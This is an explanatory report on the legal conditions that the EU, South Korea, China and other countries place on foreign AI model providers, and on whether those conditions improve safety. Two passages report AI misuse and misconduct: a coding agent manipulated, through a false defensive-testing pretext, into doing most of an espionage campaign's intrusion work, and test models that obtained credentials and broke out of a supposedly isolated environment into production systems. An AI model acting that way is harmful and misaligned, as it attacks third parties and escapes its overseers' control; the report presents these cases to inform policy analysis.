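# Host-country conditions on foreign AI model providers and their effect on safety compliance

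## What a host-country condition is and what would count as a safety gain

A host-country condition is a legal requirement that a foreign company must meet to enter or stay in a country's market. Governments have long set such conditions for cars, medicines and banks, and they now set them for artificial intelligence (AI). The products at issue are mostly general-purpose AI models, such as the large language models behind ChatGPT and Claude, which can do many different tasks and which other firms can build into their own products. A model's provider is the company that develops it and makes it available to others. A provider's home country is where it is based and develops its models, and a host country is any other country whose market it serves. The European Union (EU) counts as a single host because it makes one set of AI rules for all its members.

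A host-country condition is a legal duty, which can range from providing a contact address inside the country to running a safety test before launch. Much of the pressure that a large market puts on foreign firms is not legal. *The EU AI Act Beyond Europe* (2026), a study with evidence from four African countries, distinguishes organisations to which the EU's AI law applies directly from those affected through customers' contracts, supervisors' scrutiny, or the practical need to show proof of AI governance to win EU business. Only direct application is a host-country condition in the strict sense. The other routes still matter in explaining why a firm changed its behaviour, since a customer may have asked for the same thing before the regulator did.

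### Why governments work through market access

Most countries use AI models built elsewhere. In 2025 the United States produced 50 notable models, China 30 and South Korea 5, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), which uses data from the research group Epoch AI. Canada, France, Hong Kong and the United Kingdom produced one each. OpenAI, Google and Alibaba together released 42 of the year's 95. Notable models are not always among the most capable, and even fewer countries produce those that are. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) classifies even France and Canada as having no frontier developer, because Mistral and Cohere train their models with less computing power than the study's threshold for the frontier.

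Each of the twenty jurisdictions in that survey, including the EU, has to govern foreign models made, in the study's words, "by companies it cannot license or tax". Part of the difficulty is that a host regulator usually encounters a model only after training has fixed its capabilities, which every product using the model inherits. Only 22 per cent of the provisions that Schwab and colleagues found are in binding law. Outside the EU and South Korea, almost nothing binds the developer before release.

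A host also cannot simply send inspectors abroad. According to Chatham House, China cannot accept checks that would give outsiders access to training processes or confidential model weights (a model's trained parameters). The United States has no incentive to bind its industry by treaty when it can regulate at home.

Even the EU, with a large market and a statute in force, has had to wait for access to Anthropic's Mythos model. Anthropic announced in April 2026 that the model could outperform humans at finding and exploiting security vulnerabilities, and in June it agreed in principle to give access to the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA. On 1 July the European Commission confirmed that ENISA still did not have access, following a US export ban, according to MLex's *EU to 'intensify' Anthropic discussions over Claude Mythos access* (2026). ENISA got the model, by then Mythos 5, in September,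 three months after selected partners, according to Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, months later* (2026).

What a host does control is entry to its own market, and a provider with customers there has something to lose.

### Rules for foreigners, rules for everyone, and exclusion by origin

Some rules apply only to foreign firms. The EU AI Act requires a provider from outside the EU to appoint an authorised representative in the EU before placing a general-purpose model on the market there, a requirement that European providers do not face. The law firm Freshfields lists this representative among the separate roles that the Act creates.

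Other rules are neutral on their face but mainly affect foreign providers because they supply most of the product. *Article 2* of the EU AI Act covers anyone who places a general-purpose model on the Union market, whether the provider is based in the Union or in a third country. Mistral and OpenAI are therefore subject to the same rules, but most leading providers are American or Chinese, so the Act mostly affects foreign firms. In *The Dangers of AI Nationalism and Beggar-Thy-Neighbour Policies*, Aaronson (2025) argues that governments can discriminate against foreign firms "with or without direct intent". For example, privacy laws that keep personal data on local servers are meant to protect privacy but can also distort trade.

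Exclusion by origin goes further because it depends on where a model comes from, not on what the provider does. Among the large markets, China comes closest to it. Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold, who model AI regulation as a game between governments and companies, describe China's strict controls on foreign AI systems as part of a strategy of "sovereign AI". Open preference for domestic models seems rare elsewhere, at least in public purchasing. Schwab and colleagues found no instrument in their twenty jurisdictions that favours domestic suppliers when governments buy AI.

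These differences matter for safety as well as trade law. A local representative gives the regulator a contact but does not change the model. A neutral rule can require a test or safeguard, and the provider can enter the market by complying. A ban by origin may protect the host country from a provider it distrusts, but it removes the provider's incentive to improve safety, because no amount of testing would lift the ban.

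### Three levels of compliance

"Compliance" can mean at least three things. Formal compliance means meeting a rule through documents, appointments or notices, without changing the model or how the provider develops and runs it. Substantive change means the provider changed its testing, security, safeguards or release decisions because of the rule. Reduced risk means expected harm is lower than it would have been without the rule.

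Suppose a host country requires every provider to publish a report on the severe risks of its models. A provider that has already run tests for its own purposes writes up the results, sends the report to the authority and posts it online. It has complied in full without running an extra test, tightening security or moving a launch date. Now suppose that while drafting the report, its staff notice they never checked whether the model can help an attacker break into a company network. They run the test, find that it can, and delay the release until they have added a safeguard. This change is substantive, but it may not reduce the risk, because attackers may get around the safeguard within a week or switch to an open-weight model (one whose trained parameters anyone can download and run) that lacks it.

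Some evidence shows how common bare formal compliance is, though it covers a broader and less prominent group than the leading providers. *Studying AI Act Mentions* (2026) examined model cards, the descriptive pages that accompany models, on the sharing platform Hugging Face. Of the 1,394 cards that named the AI Act by early September 2026, 1,128 did so mostly in short statements about who is responsible for compliance, with nothing on how anyone achieves it. This shows what references to the Act typically contain, but it does not measure how many publishers comply, because they can document compliance without naming the Act.

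Stanford HAI notes that several of the most resource-intensive models are released without parameter counts, dataset sizes or training duration. A mandatory report may give outside experts their first chance to find a mistake, but the safety gain comes from what happens after someone reads it.

### Local harms and harms that cross borders

When a chatbot leaks personal data or produces material that is illegal in some countries but not others, the harm occurs largely where its users are. The provider can delete the data or filter what users in one country receive, so changing the service only in that country can be a good remedy for the people its rule protects.

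Severe risks such as misuse for cyberattack are different, because a safeguard helps against them only if the provider applies it wherever the attacker might be. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) describes an espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025. A state-sponsored group got Anthropic's coding agent to take part by presenting the work as defensive security testing. The agent did an estimated 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work against roughly thirty organisations, and a small number of the intrusions succeeded. If one of the victims' governments had required stronger safeguards for every account opened on its territory, the attackers could have used accounts opened elsewhere.

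Loss of control, in which people can no longer reliably correct, interrupt or shut down a system, can happen before a model reaches the market. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that several of its models, running with reduced safeguards in a test environment it believed was isolated, had obtained credentials, found an unknown vulnerability and reached Hugging Face's production systems. Woodward and Rogoyski blame people rather than models "gone rogue", as the press put it, because OpenAI had lowered the safeguards and had not isolated the environment properly. Either way, the failure happened during the developer's own testing. A condition that applied only to public release would not have covered it, but one that included internal testing and security might have.

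The two kinds of harm sometimes overlap. Schwab and colleagues point out that whether a model can generate sexual imagery of children depends on its training data and safety tuning, but the images can appear in any country the model reaches. A local filter helps in this case, though a better-trained model would help more. Still, a condition can work against illegal content but not against cyberattacks, and an overall verdict on "AI safety" would hide that difference.

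### The case for conditions and the case against

The argument that host-country conditions make foreign providers safer rests on four premises:

1. The provider responds. It values the market enough to act on the rule instead of ignoring it or leaving.
2. The response is substantive, and goes beyond paperwork.
3. The change reaches the place where the risk arises, which may be a training run or an internal test in another country.
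4. The gain exceeds the losses from duplicated work, withdrawn services or weakened security.

All four have to hold. A provider may respond quickly and spend heavily, but that may not improve safety if the money goes to translations and legal opinions.

Supporters of host-country conditions argue that large markets are costly to abandon, and that a provider that must improve a model for one host may find it cheaper to ship the improved model everywhere. This reasoning is central to the "Brussels effect", the spread of EU rules beyond the EU. Iradukunda (2025), as summarised by Schwab and colleagues, applies it to the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, arguing that because the code's safety measures work on the model itself, customising models for each market would cost too much, so the code becomes a global baseline for the companies that sign it. The *International AI Safety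 Report 2026* (2026) notes that harm may occur in countries other than the one where developers built the system. If those countries set no conditions, they depend on whatever the home country requires.

The rival view, the fragmentation thesis, holds that conditions mostly produce separate paperwork, separate product versions and withdrawn services, and that they can leave everyone less safe. It starts from divisibility, which is how cheaply a provider can follow a rule in one country and ignore it elsewhere. Christoph (2026), also summarised by Schwab and colleagues, contrasts AI with data protection. EU privacy law made firms rebuild their data systems, after which they had no economic reason to keep a weaker system for other markets. An AI provider can keep the trained model identical everywhere and vary only the documents around it. Building the model is the expensive part, and the provider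 has already paid for it. On this account, stricter conditions add documentation without changing the model.

If the host sets a condition that actually constrains the provider, the provider may evade it or leave, and Lancieri and colleagues count both among the normal outcomes of their game. The problems grow when several hosts act at once. *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (2026) warns that diverging and conflicting regimes raise compliance costs and hinder accountability, and the *International AI Safety Report* adds that incompatible standards can make safety measures less effective. Few people know how to test a model for dangerous capabilities, and fitting one test into several national templates leaves them less time for testing. The law student Aryan Sharma argues in Völkerrechtsblog's *When AI Rules Diverge* (2026) that local storage rules can open new points of attack. Leicht, in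 *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong*, calls the idea that middle powers can substantially influence frontier development in the United States and China "untenable" and wants them to work on deployment at home.

The two camps disagree less than they seem to. Leicht's advice is compatible with many conditions on how companies deploy AI locally, which is where privacy breaches and illegal content arise. Christoph makes an exception for the most advanced general-purpose models, where a duty to mitigate risk may eventually require changes to the model itself, provided that the EU specifies the duty early enough. They disagree mainly about severe risks, and about whether host countries can write duties covering the model itself and the developer's own premises before the important decisions are made.

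A dated change in testing, security or release would be evidence that the conditions improve safety, provided that the company had not already planned it and its home country did not already require it. For severe risks, the change would also have to apply in every market or to the provider's internal practice, and outside testers would have to find the model harder to misuse. The opposite findings would support the fragmentation thesis: the same model released everywhere with different paperwork for each regulator, safety staff moved from testing to form-filling, breaches traced to duplicated local systems, or users switching to less safe products after a provider withdrew. A provider's failure to launch a model proves little by itself, because sometimes the rule was meant to hold back a dangerous model.

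The Mythos affair shows why it is hard to tell whether a host-country condition caused a safety gain. IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model* quoted a Commission spokesperson as saying in the spring that the EU would secure access "if needed" once its enforcement powers began in August. Access followed in September, which looks like a response to legal pressure, but the US export ban had held Mythos up in the meantime, and ENISA had OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra within about a week of its release under the same law. The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra* reports that the Commission has not said whether pressure produced the agreement. Neither the Commission nor Anthropic has said which configuration of Mythos ENISA is testing, and it is unclear what would happen if the tests found a serious problem.

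## Conditions that countries now place on foreign AI providers

The laws now in force require very different things of foreign providers, and what a law requires matters more than how strict it sounds.

### What the conditions demand

Some host countries require providers to register a model or get it approved before launch. A regulator that can refuse approval can keep a dangerous model from reaching the country's users. Registration is weaker, since it only tells the regulator that the model exists and who is responsible for it. Approval only protects against the risks the regulator tests for, so a regulator that screens answers only for banned political content would not catch a model that writes effective malware.

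A local representative lets the regulator serve an order on someone within reach of the local courts, which makes every other duty easier to enforce against a company with no staff in the country. The representative is only a mailing address if the company has no other duties worth enforcing.

Documentation and disclosure can help a hospital avoid using a model where it fails, and let a regulator compare test results with the provider's public claims. Risk management duties go further because they require the provider to look for dangers and reduce them. Under a broadly worded law, that work starts during training. Incident reports are filed after someone has been harmed, but they may prevent further harm if the regulator passes the warning on.

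Inspection lets a host country check a provider's claims. It requires staff who know what to look for, and it adds a security risk because model weights can leak through anyone who has access to them. Exclusion protects only the host country's users, or some of them.

### The European Union

The EU AI Act combines most of these conditions in layers. *Article 53*, in the European Commission's consolidated text of July 2026, gives every provider of a general-purpose model four duties, none of which requires the model to be safe. The provider must document how it trained and tested the model and what its evaluations found, and give this technical documentation to the authorities on request. It must give firms that build on the model enough information to understand its capabilities and limits. It must also have a policy for complying with EU copyright law and publish a summary of the content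 it used for training.

A provider from outside the EU must also give its authorised representative a written mandate. Article 54 lists what the mandate must cover (2024 text, reproduced at artificialintelligenceact.eu). The representative must verify that the technical documentation exists and that the provider has met its duties under Article 53 and, for the most capable models, Article 55. It must keep a copy of the documentation available to the authorities for ten years after the model's launch. On a reasoned request, it must give the authorities whatever they need to judge compliance and cooperate in any action they take, including when another company has built the model into its own product. The authorities may deal with the representative in addition to the provider or instead of it.

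If the representative has reason to think that the provider is breaking the Act, it must end the mandate and immediately tell the AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator, why. In principle, this gives the AI Office a source with access to the provider's documentation. A resignation would also create a commercial problem for a foreign provider, which needs a representative before it can launch its next model. But the provider chooses the representative, and a law firm that sees only finished documents will rarely have reason to doubt them.

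Open-source models get an exception. The provider need not appoint a representative, keep technical documentation for the authorities or inform downstream firms. To qualify, it must release the model under a licence that lets anyone use, modify and share it, and publish the weights along with information on the model's architecture and use. The European Commission's *General FAQ* adds that the provider may not make money from the model. The copyright policy and the training summary remain compulsory. The exception does not cover models that pose "systemic risk", so a foreign provider can lawfully release a modest open-weight model across Europe without a representative there, but not a very powerful one.

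The Act defines systemic risks as risks specific to the most capable models that could significantly affect the EU market, including by harming public health, safety or fundamental rights. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55*, these risks can spread "at scale across the value chain". The Act presumes that a model is among the most capable once its training has used more than 10²⁵ computing operations, and the Commission can designate others. A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold or learning that it will. It can argue that its model is less capable than its training compute suggests, but if the Commission rejects the argument, the duties apply from the moment the model crossed the threshold.

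The duties in Article 55 are the most likely to change a provider's conduct. The provider must evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model misbehave. It must also assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents without undue delay, and protect the model and its physical infrastructure against theft and misuse. According to the Commission's FAQ, the systemic risks include those from a model's development as well as its sale or use. Under the FAQ, some internal use also counts as placing a model on the market, if the provider needs that use to serve others or if it affects people's rights in the Union. Use solely for research inside a California laboratory probably falls outside this definition. But for a model that reaches the EU market, the duties cover much more of what happens on the developer's own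 premises than a rule about public release would. Providers can use the EU's code of practice to show compliance or propose another adequate method.

The Commission has been able to enforce these obligations since 2 August 2026. Under Article 91, it may demand the provider's documentation and any other information it needs to assess compliance. It can send the request to the provider's representative, but the provider remains responsible if a lawyer supplies false information on its behalf. Article 92 allows the AI Office to evaluate a model itself, or through independent experts, when the documents are insufficient or when it is investigating systemic risk. Under Article 93, the Commission may then ask the provider to comply, mitigate risks, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model, and it may fine a provider that refuses.

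In July, the European Commission set out how deeply it can evaluate a model. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) allows it to demand access that includes source code, model weights, hosting infrastructure and internal access, up to every level that the provider's employees have. The Commission may also tell the provider to switch off logging that would show what the evaluators did. An expert's independence depends partly on having had no contract with any provider for at least the previous twelve months. This condition is sensible, but it will shrink the already small pool of people who can test frontier models.

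The same regulation contains perhaps the strongest market-access power in the Act. In urgent cases, such as those involving a risk of serious damage to health or safety, the Commission can keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings if it makes a prima facie finding that the provider has broken the law. In ordinary proceedings, the provider gets at least 21 days to answer the preliminary findings.

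Fines under Article 101 can reach 3 per cent of the provider's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can fine a provider for intentionally or negligently breaking its duties, for withholding information, supplying misleading information, ignoring a requested measure or refusing access for an evaluation. The Court of Justice can cancel or raise a fine.

A provider that has notified the Commission and completed its paperwork can release a model without waiting for approval. The law firm Wilson Sonsini's WSGR Data Advisor reports that the AI Office prefers to start with "technical compliance dialogues" and use formal powers only if those fail. Providers of models placed on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The AI Omnibus, the 2026 law that amended the Act, postponed the main rules for high-risk AI systems, such as those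 used in hiring, to December 2027 and August 2028, but it did not change the duties on general-purpose models.

### South Korea

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. It covers conduct abroad that affects the Korean market or Korean users. As the lawyer 이 (2026) points out in *국내대리인 역할은 무엇?*, a company that offers a Korean-language service therefore cannot avoid the Act by keeping its servers and offices outside Korea.

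The law firm Cooley summarises the Act's main duties, which depend on the kind of AI. Providers of generative AI must tell users in advance that they are dealing with AI and label what it produces. "High-impact" AI needs human oversight, a plan for protecting users and a meaningful explanation of its results. This category includes medical devices, nuclear facilities, loan decisions and student assessment, according to CSET's English translation of the law, *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust* (2025). Operators of very large models must manage risks over the system's whole life and report the outcome to the Ministry of Science and ICT. This last group is small, since a model must exceed 10²⁶ training operations, use state-of-the-art technology and have a potentially broad effect on fundamental rights, according to the US Commercial Service's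 *South Korea AI Basic Act*.

A foreign AI company with no address or business office in Korea must appoint a domestic representative if it meets any one of these tests:

- its total revenue in the previous year was at least 1 trillion won (roughly $700 million);
- its revenue from AI services in the previous year was at least 10 billion won;
- it had an average of at least one million daily users in Korea over the last three months of the previous year;
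- the ministry has fined it for ignoring a suspension or corrective order.

A company with a Korean subsidiary may still need a domestic representative if its foreign headquarters operates the service, according to a ministry official cited in *국내 대리인 신고 '앤트로픽'뿐…정부, 해외 AI 기업과 연내 회동* (이, 2026). The official said the requirement depends on who actually operates the service.

The first three tests measure size, so a large foreign retailer with a harmless shopping assistant may have to appoint a representative, while a small foreign firm that sells software for rejecting job applicants may not have to. ITIF's *One Law Sets South Korea's AI Policy* (2025) therefore proposed dropping the revenue and user thresholds and basing stricter oversight on whether a system is high-impact, for foreign and domestic firms alike. That is a fair point about safety, but regulators have some reason to start with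 large companies, because they have to find a company before they can assess its products. Mok's *South Korea May Regret Being First with New AI Law* (2026) reports that the law covers few foreign firms, giving Google and OpenAI as examples, and that Korean companies complain that they bear the heavier burden.

The representative has three tasks: submitting the results of the safety measures for very large models, asking the ministry whether a system counts as high-impact, and supporting the provider's safety measures for high-impact AI, which includes checking that the documents are accurate and current. If the representative commits a breach in these tasks, the law treats it as the provider's own. The list does not include a duty like the EU representative's to resign and report its client.

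Korea's penalties are tiny compared with the EU's. The maximum administrative fine is 30 million won, about $20,000. For failing to appoint a representative, the Act's enforcement decree sets a flat fine of 20 million won, however often the company offends. Under its rules for general-purpose models, the EU could fine a company with annual revenue of 1 trillion won, Korea's threshold for needing a representative, up to 3 per cent of that revenue. That is 30 billion won, a thousand times the Korean maximum. The gap is far wider for the largest providers, because the EU's ceiling rises with turnover and Korea's does not. *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (Lee, 2026) concludes that the fine would not be meaningful to most medium-sized or large companies. It compares the fine with a €35 million maximum in the EU Act, but that maximum applies to prohibited uses of AI, so the general-purpose model rules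 are a fairer comparison.

Oddly, the law is also quicker to fine companies over a missing representative than over missing safeguards. Chambers' *Doing Business In* (2026) explains that failing to appoint or report a representative leads straight to a fine, with no corrective order first, whereas a company that neglects its duties for high-impact AI is fined only if it then ignores a formal order.

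Korea's ministry does have a stronger power. It can order a provider to suspend a service that threatens safety, but the fine for ignoring the order is also capped at 30 million won. For a company with Korean customers and a reputation to protect, the order itself probably matters more than the fine. It is harder to answer Lee's broader criticism that the assessments and reports cover processes but include little about whether the resulting system is safe. When xAI's Grok could turn ordinary photographs into sexual images in January 2026, the Act would have required a watermark on the images and a fine for omitting it.

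Even these fines are mostly on hold. When the Ministry of Science and ICT published the draft decree in November 2025, it promised a grace period of at least one year. Until that period ends, the ministry is generally deferring both investigations and fines, except in cases of serious social harm such as deaths or human-rights violations. By early August 2026, Anthropic was the only foreign provider that had both designated a representative and reported it to the ministry. Google had applied and was correcting its filing. OpenAI had not finished, although Digital Today reports that OpenAI says it will follow the rule. Some in the industry attribute the delay to the companies' existing working contacts in the ministry. Others attribute it to a bill from May that would change the requirements, including by favoring a provider's Korean subsidiary as representative. Both explanations are plausible,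 and neither gives reason to think the companies feared the fine.

A second representative rule takes effect on 21 January 2027 under Korea's e-commerce law. It covers OpenAI, Google, Apple and Alibaba, according to a Korea Times report by Lee (2026), *Apple, Google, OpenAI face tighter FTC scrutiny over Korean representative rule*. The threshold is one million monthly users, and the Fair Trade Commission says it will immediately investigate companies without a representative. The rule should help customers who want refunds, but it doesn't affect how companies train their models.

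### China

China requires something close to a licence for public generative AI services. The Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services, in force since August 2023, cover services that generate text, images, audio or video for the public in mainland China. If a service can influence public opinion or mobilise people, as nearly any public chatbot can, its provider must carry out a security assessment and file its algorithm with the authorities, led by the Cyberspace Administration of China. Companies that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the Chinese public are exempt, so the measures do not cover models used only internally.

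TC260-003, a technical document that China's cybersecurity standards committee issued in February 2024, spelled out the assessment. It listed 31 kinds of risk, including discrimination, infringement of intellectual property and content that threatens state power, and required at least 90 per cent of a sample of the model's answers to pass. This pre-launch testing has real consequences for providers and makes them change what their models say. However, most of it concerns content, and it offers much less protection against cyberattacks or loss of control. The Interim Measures also oblige providers to cooperate with inspections and explain their training data and algorithms.

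China's rules come close to excluding foreign models. The Interim Measures allow the Cyberspace Administration to arrange "technical measures" against a non-compliant service from abroad, which means blocking it. Under TC260-003, companies building on someone else's foundation model also had to use one already on file with the authorities, so a Chinese app maker could not connect its public chatbot to an unregistered American model. An American provider could in theory apply, but OpenAI and Anthropic do not offer their services in mainland China and are not trying to meet these conditions, so the conditions cannot improve their conduct.

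### Vietnam, Kazakhstan, India, Brazil and Russia

Vietnam's Law on Artificial Intelligence took effect on 1 March 2026. A foreign provider of a high-risk system needs a legal contact point in Vietnam. If the system must be certified before use, the provider needs a commercial presence or an authorised representative there. The requirements for local presence rise with the system's risk, which is close to what ITIF wanted from Korea. Most systems already in use when the law took effect have twelve months to comply, and those in health, education and finance have eighteen.

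Kazakhstan's AI law, which President Tokayev signed in November 2025, took effect in January 2026. It bans some uses, such as manipulating people and social scoring, and requires labels on synthetic content. These rules do not single out foreign developers, and they cover how a system treats its users, not how its developer tested it.

On 1 March 2024, India's IT ministry issued an advisory telling platforms to get the government's explicit permission before offering "under-tested" or unreliable AI models to Indian users. The advisory did not specify what test a model had to pass or how to apply for permission, and start-ups and investors objected at once. A second advisory replaced it on 15 March, dropping the permission requirement and asking platforms to label such models as possibly unreliable. India's binding rules have since concentrated on content. Amendments to its IT rules, in force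 since 20 February 2026, require labels on synthetic material and give platforms three hours to remove unlawful content after an official order. These requirements can help victims of deepfakes, but a provider can meet them without changing the underlying model.

Brazil's Senate passed a general AI bill, number 2338 of 2023, in December 2024 and sent it to the Chamber of Deputies. A narrower law, the Digital Statute for Children and Adolescents, has been in force since March 2026 and covers some chatbots. It applies to online services that are aimed at minors or that minors are likely to use, and requires foreign providers to keep a legal representative in Brazil. Fines can reach 10 per cent of a group's Brazilian revenue, up to 50 million reais per breach. Because the harm to these children occurs in Brazil, a version made safer only for them would still be worthwhile.

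Russia relies on a general internet law from 2021, often called the "landing law". A foreign online service with more than 500,000 daily users in Russia must open a local office and register with Roskomnadzor, the communications regulator. Penalties escalate from advertising and payment bans to blocking. The law requires no safety test. Its main effect is to put staff and assets within the state's reach, which a government can use to demand censorship as easily as safeguards.

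Australia has begun work on legislation that would require risk assessments and incident reports, according to *프런티어 AI, 규제 틀 안으로…안전관리 의무화 확산* (김, 2026).

### The United States as a host

The United States, usually discussed as a home to AI providers, also hosts Chinese models, and its government has mostly responded by excluding them. The defence authorisation act signed in December 2025 directs the Pentagon to keep AI made by the Chinese company DeepSeek off its systems. Texas had banned DeepSeek from state government devices in January 2025, and other states followed.

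These measures may be reasonable even though a provider can't get them lifted by passing a test. A defence ministry has good reason to worry about where its data goes and whether an adversary has tampered with the software, and no safety report from the developer would resolve those worries. But the measures cover only government use. A private American company can still download DeepSeek's weights and run them on its own servers, which largely removes the risk of data flowing to China but doesn't fix weak safeguards.

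New York's AI safety law, which takes effect in 2027, applies to developers based on what they do, regardless of nationality. The state has already begun registering companies.

### The conditions side by side

| Jurisdiction | Main condition | Trigger | Sanction | Status and date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU | Representative and documentation; for the most capable models, also risk mitigation, incident reports and security | Placing a general-purpose model on the EU market; extra duties for systemic risk | Restriction or withdrawal; fines up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Enforceable since 2 August 2026; older models have until August 2027 |
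| South Korea | Representative, user notices and labels; safety duties for high-impact and very large AI | For the representative: 1 trillion won total revenue, 10 billion won AI revenue, one million daily users, or an earlier fine for defying an order | Suspension order; fines up to 30 million won | In force since 22 January 2026; fines mostly deferred for at least a year |
| China | Security assessment and algorithm filing | Public generative AI service able to influence opinion or mobilise people | Suspension; blocking of services from abroad | In force since August 2023 |
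| Vietnam | Contact point, or a commercial presence or representative | High-risk system; stricter where certification is compulsory | Administrative penalties | In force since 1 March 2026; transition for existing systems |
| Kazakhstan | Bans on certain uses; labels on synthetic content | Use of AI systems in Kazakhstan | Administrative fines | In force since January 2026 |
| India | Labels and fast removal of unlawful content | Platforms that create or carry synthetic content | Loss of legal protection for users' content | In force since 20 February 2026; permission advisory dropped in March 2024 |
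| Brazil | Legal representative; protection of minors | Online service that minors are likely to use | Fines up to 10% of Brazilian revenue, capped at 50 million reais per breach; suspension | In force since March 2026; Senate passed the general AI bill in December 2024 |
| Russia | Local office and registration | More than 500,000 daily users in Russia | Advertising and payment bans; blocking | In force since 2021 |
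| United States | Exclusion of DeepSeek from Pentagon systems and some state devices | Identity of the developer | Removal from government systems | State bans since January 2025; Pentagon rule since December 2025 |

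## How a provider chooses between complying, adapting locally and leaving

A provider facing one of these conditions can change its model for everyone, make a separate version for one country, file the paperwork and change nothing else, or stop serving the country. It will usually pick the option that costs least. Legal scholars worked out much of this reasoning for other industries years before the AI Act.

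### Bradford's five conditions

Anu Bradford's *The Brussels Effect* (2012) set out the theory of the Brussels effect: because companies want to sell to Europeans, the EU can spread its rules without treaties or threats. In a later interview, *The European Union in a globalised world* (2021), she gives five conditions, all of which have to hold:

1. **Market size.** The market is large and uniform enough that global companies can't afford to stay away.
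2. **Regulatory capacity.** The government has institutions that can turn the size of its market into workable, enforced rules.
3. **Strict rules.** It has the political will to demand more than other countries do.
4. **Targets that cannot move away.** Consumers stay where they are, so a company selling to people in Lyon has to follow the rules that apply in Lyon. Capital can go elsewhere.
5. **Non-divisibility.** Companies find it better to follow one standard everywhere than to take advantage of laxer rules abroad.

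Bradford thinks the fifth condition matters most and gives three reasons it might hold. The law may leave no choice. For example, two companies cannot complete a global merger in one country and abandon it in another. The technology may be hard to separate. Or separation may be possible but wasteful, because the company loses the savings of producing at scale.

In her view only the EU meets all five conditions. Vietnam and Kazakhstan plainly fail the first.

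Mei and Broyde (2025), in *Reclaiming Constitutional Authority of Algorithmic Power*, object that Bradford mistakes compliance for approval of European values. They argue that Meta changed its data systems because Europe supplies roughly a quarter of its revenue and had fined it more than €2.5 billion. Bradford's mechanism also relies on market incentives, so the dispute is mainly about legitimacy, but it matters in practice because a company that complies only to avoid a penalty will stop when the penalty becomes unlikely.

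### The 2022 forecast and events since

*The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (Siegmann and Anderljung, 2022) applied the theory to AI a few months before ChatGPT came out. It is based on the Commission's 2021 draft of the AI Act, which still had years of negotiation ahead, so its conclusions about the law are forecasts.

They split the company's choice into whether Europe is still worth serving under the new rule and, if so, whether to sell the European version elsewhere. Selling one version everywhere saves the cost of maintaining a second product. But the company may have to pay extra for each customer who gets that version, and it loses sales if people outside Europe like the compliant product less.

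The choice depends largely on how early in development the two versions have to separate, or "fork". Changing the training data is an early fork and can require two parallel development processes. A late fork may need only a different screen or setting. Tesla, for instance, used a software update to restrict Autopilot in Europe without changing its cars elsewhere.

Siegmann and Anderljung expected companies to apply parts of the Act worldwide, particularly the rules for high-risk systems. Medical devices were among their strongest cases, because manufacturers tend to sell one device globally and would have to repeat expensive studies for a second version. They expected little global effect on credit scoring and government uses, where products already differ by country. For general-purpose models, much depended on whether the final law would cover them and whether compliance would require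 changes to training. Two months earlier, Alex Engler was more cautious in Brookings' *The EU AI Act will have global impact*. According to Crum (2025), in *Brussels effect or experimentalism?*, Engler expected companies to vary widely in their ability to get round the rules, separate their European operations or push back.

The main forecast is still untested because the AI Omnibus postponed the high-risk rules six days before they were due to apply, according to the Washington Examiner's *Europe wrote the AI rulebook Washington is arguing about*. The final Act does include rules for general-purpose models, and these are now enforceable, so what was a side question in 2022 can be checked first.

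Siegmann and Anderljung also thought other countries would probably copy parts of the Act. *Burying the Brussels Effect*, from the US think tank CEPA, found that few had. Peru had passed laws modelled on the EU's, and only Canada and Brazil were drafting similar ones. South Korea, Vietnam and Kazakhstan now have AI laws too. But Siegmann and Anderljung warn that a similar law is evidence of EU influence only if the EU helped to cause it.

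A Thomson Reuters Foundation analysis of almost 3,000 companies is more encouraging. Nearly half of those that cite the AI Act in their disclosures have their headquarters outside the EU, with the largest share of these in the United States. The Brussels Times' opinion article *Is the EU AI Act reviving the Brussels Effect?* (2026) treats this as a sign that the Act's influence is spreading. It's a weak sign, since citing a law takes almost no effort, and the article concedes that influence is not the same as impact.

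The theory may also fit AI less well than it fit privacy. Mok (2025), in *Is There Still a Brussels Effect for Artificial Intelligence?*, points out that many governments now want their own language models and control over their own data, which makes a single global product less practical. Crum argues that the risks of AI are so uncertain that the Act had to stay procedural and open-ended, which leaves less of a fixed standard to export. Crum also doubts that the AI market will be as concentrated as the internet's, but this is less convincing for the most capable models, which still come from a handful of companies.

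### A simple model of the choice

Siegmann and Anderljung's two decisions leave out the company that stays in the market and does only the paperwork. A model with four options can include it. For each rule, the provider compares:

- **G**, the cost of changing the product worldwide, including any sales lost elsewhere;
- **L**, the cost of building and running a local version;
- **F + p × penalty**, the cost of formal compliance plus the expected penalty, where p is the probability of being penalised;
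- **M**, the local profit it gives up by leaving.

The provider then picks the option that costs least. The figures below are invented and in millions of dollars. The penalty of 900 is the EU's maximum fine for general-purpose models, 3 per cent of annual turnover, applied to a company with a turnover of $30 billion.

| Situation | Change worldwide (G) | Local version (L) | Formal compliance | Leave (M) | Cheapest |
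|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large market, rule about outputs | 150 | 60 | 10 + 20% × 900 = 190 | 400 | Local version |
| Large market, rule about training or security | 150 | 500 | 10 + 20% × 900 = 190 | 400 | Worldwide change |
| One small market, rule about training or security | 150 | 500 | 10 + 30 = 40 | 30 | Leave |
| Ten small markets, one common rule about training or security | 150 | 500 | 10 + 300 = 310 | 300 | Worldwide change |

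In the large market, the provider responds to a rule about outputs by making a local version. If the rule is about training or security, a separate version costs 500, because the provider would have to train and secure a second model. It is then cheapest to change the product for everyone.

This is a small example of the Brussels effect. A market worth 100 would get a local version under the output rule, where the cheapest way to comply in substance costs 60, but could lose the service under the training rule, where it costs 150. The drawback is that the rules most likely to reduce severe risks are also the hardest for a medium-sized market to impose alone.

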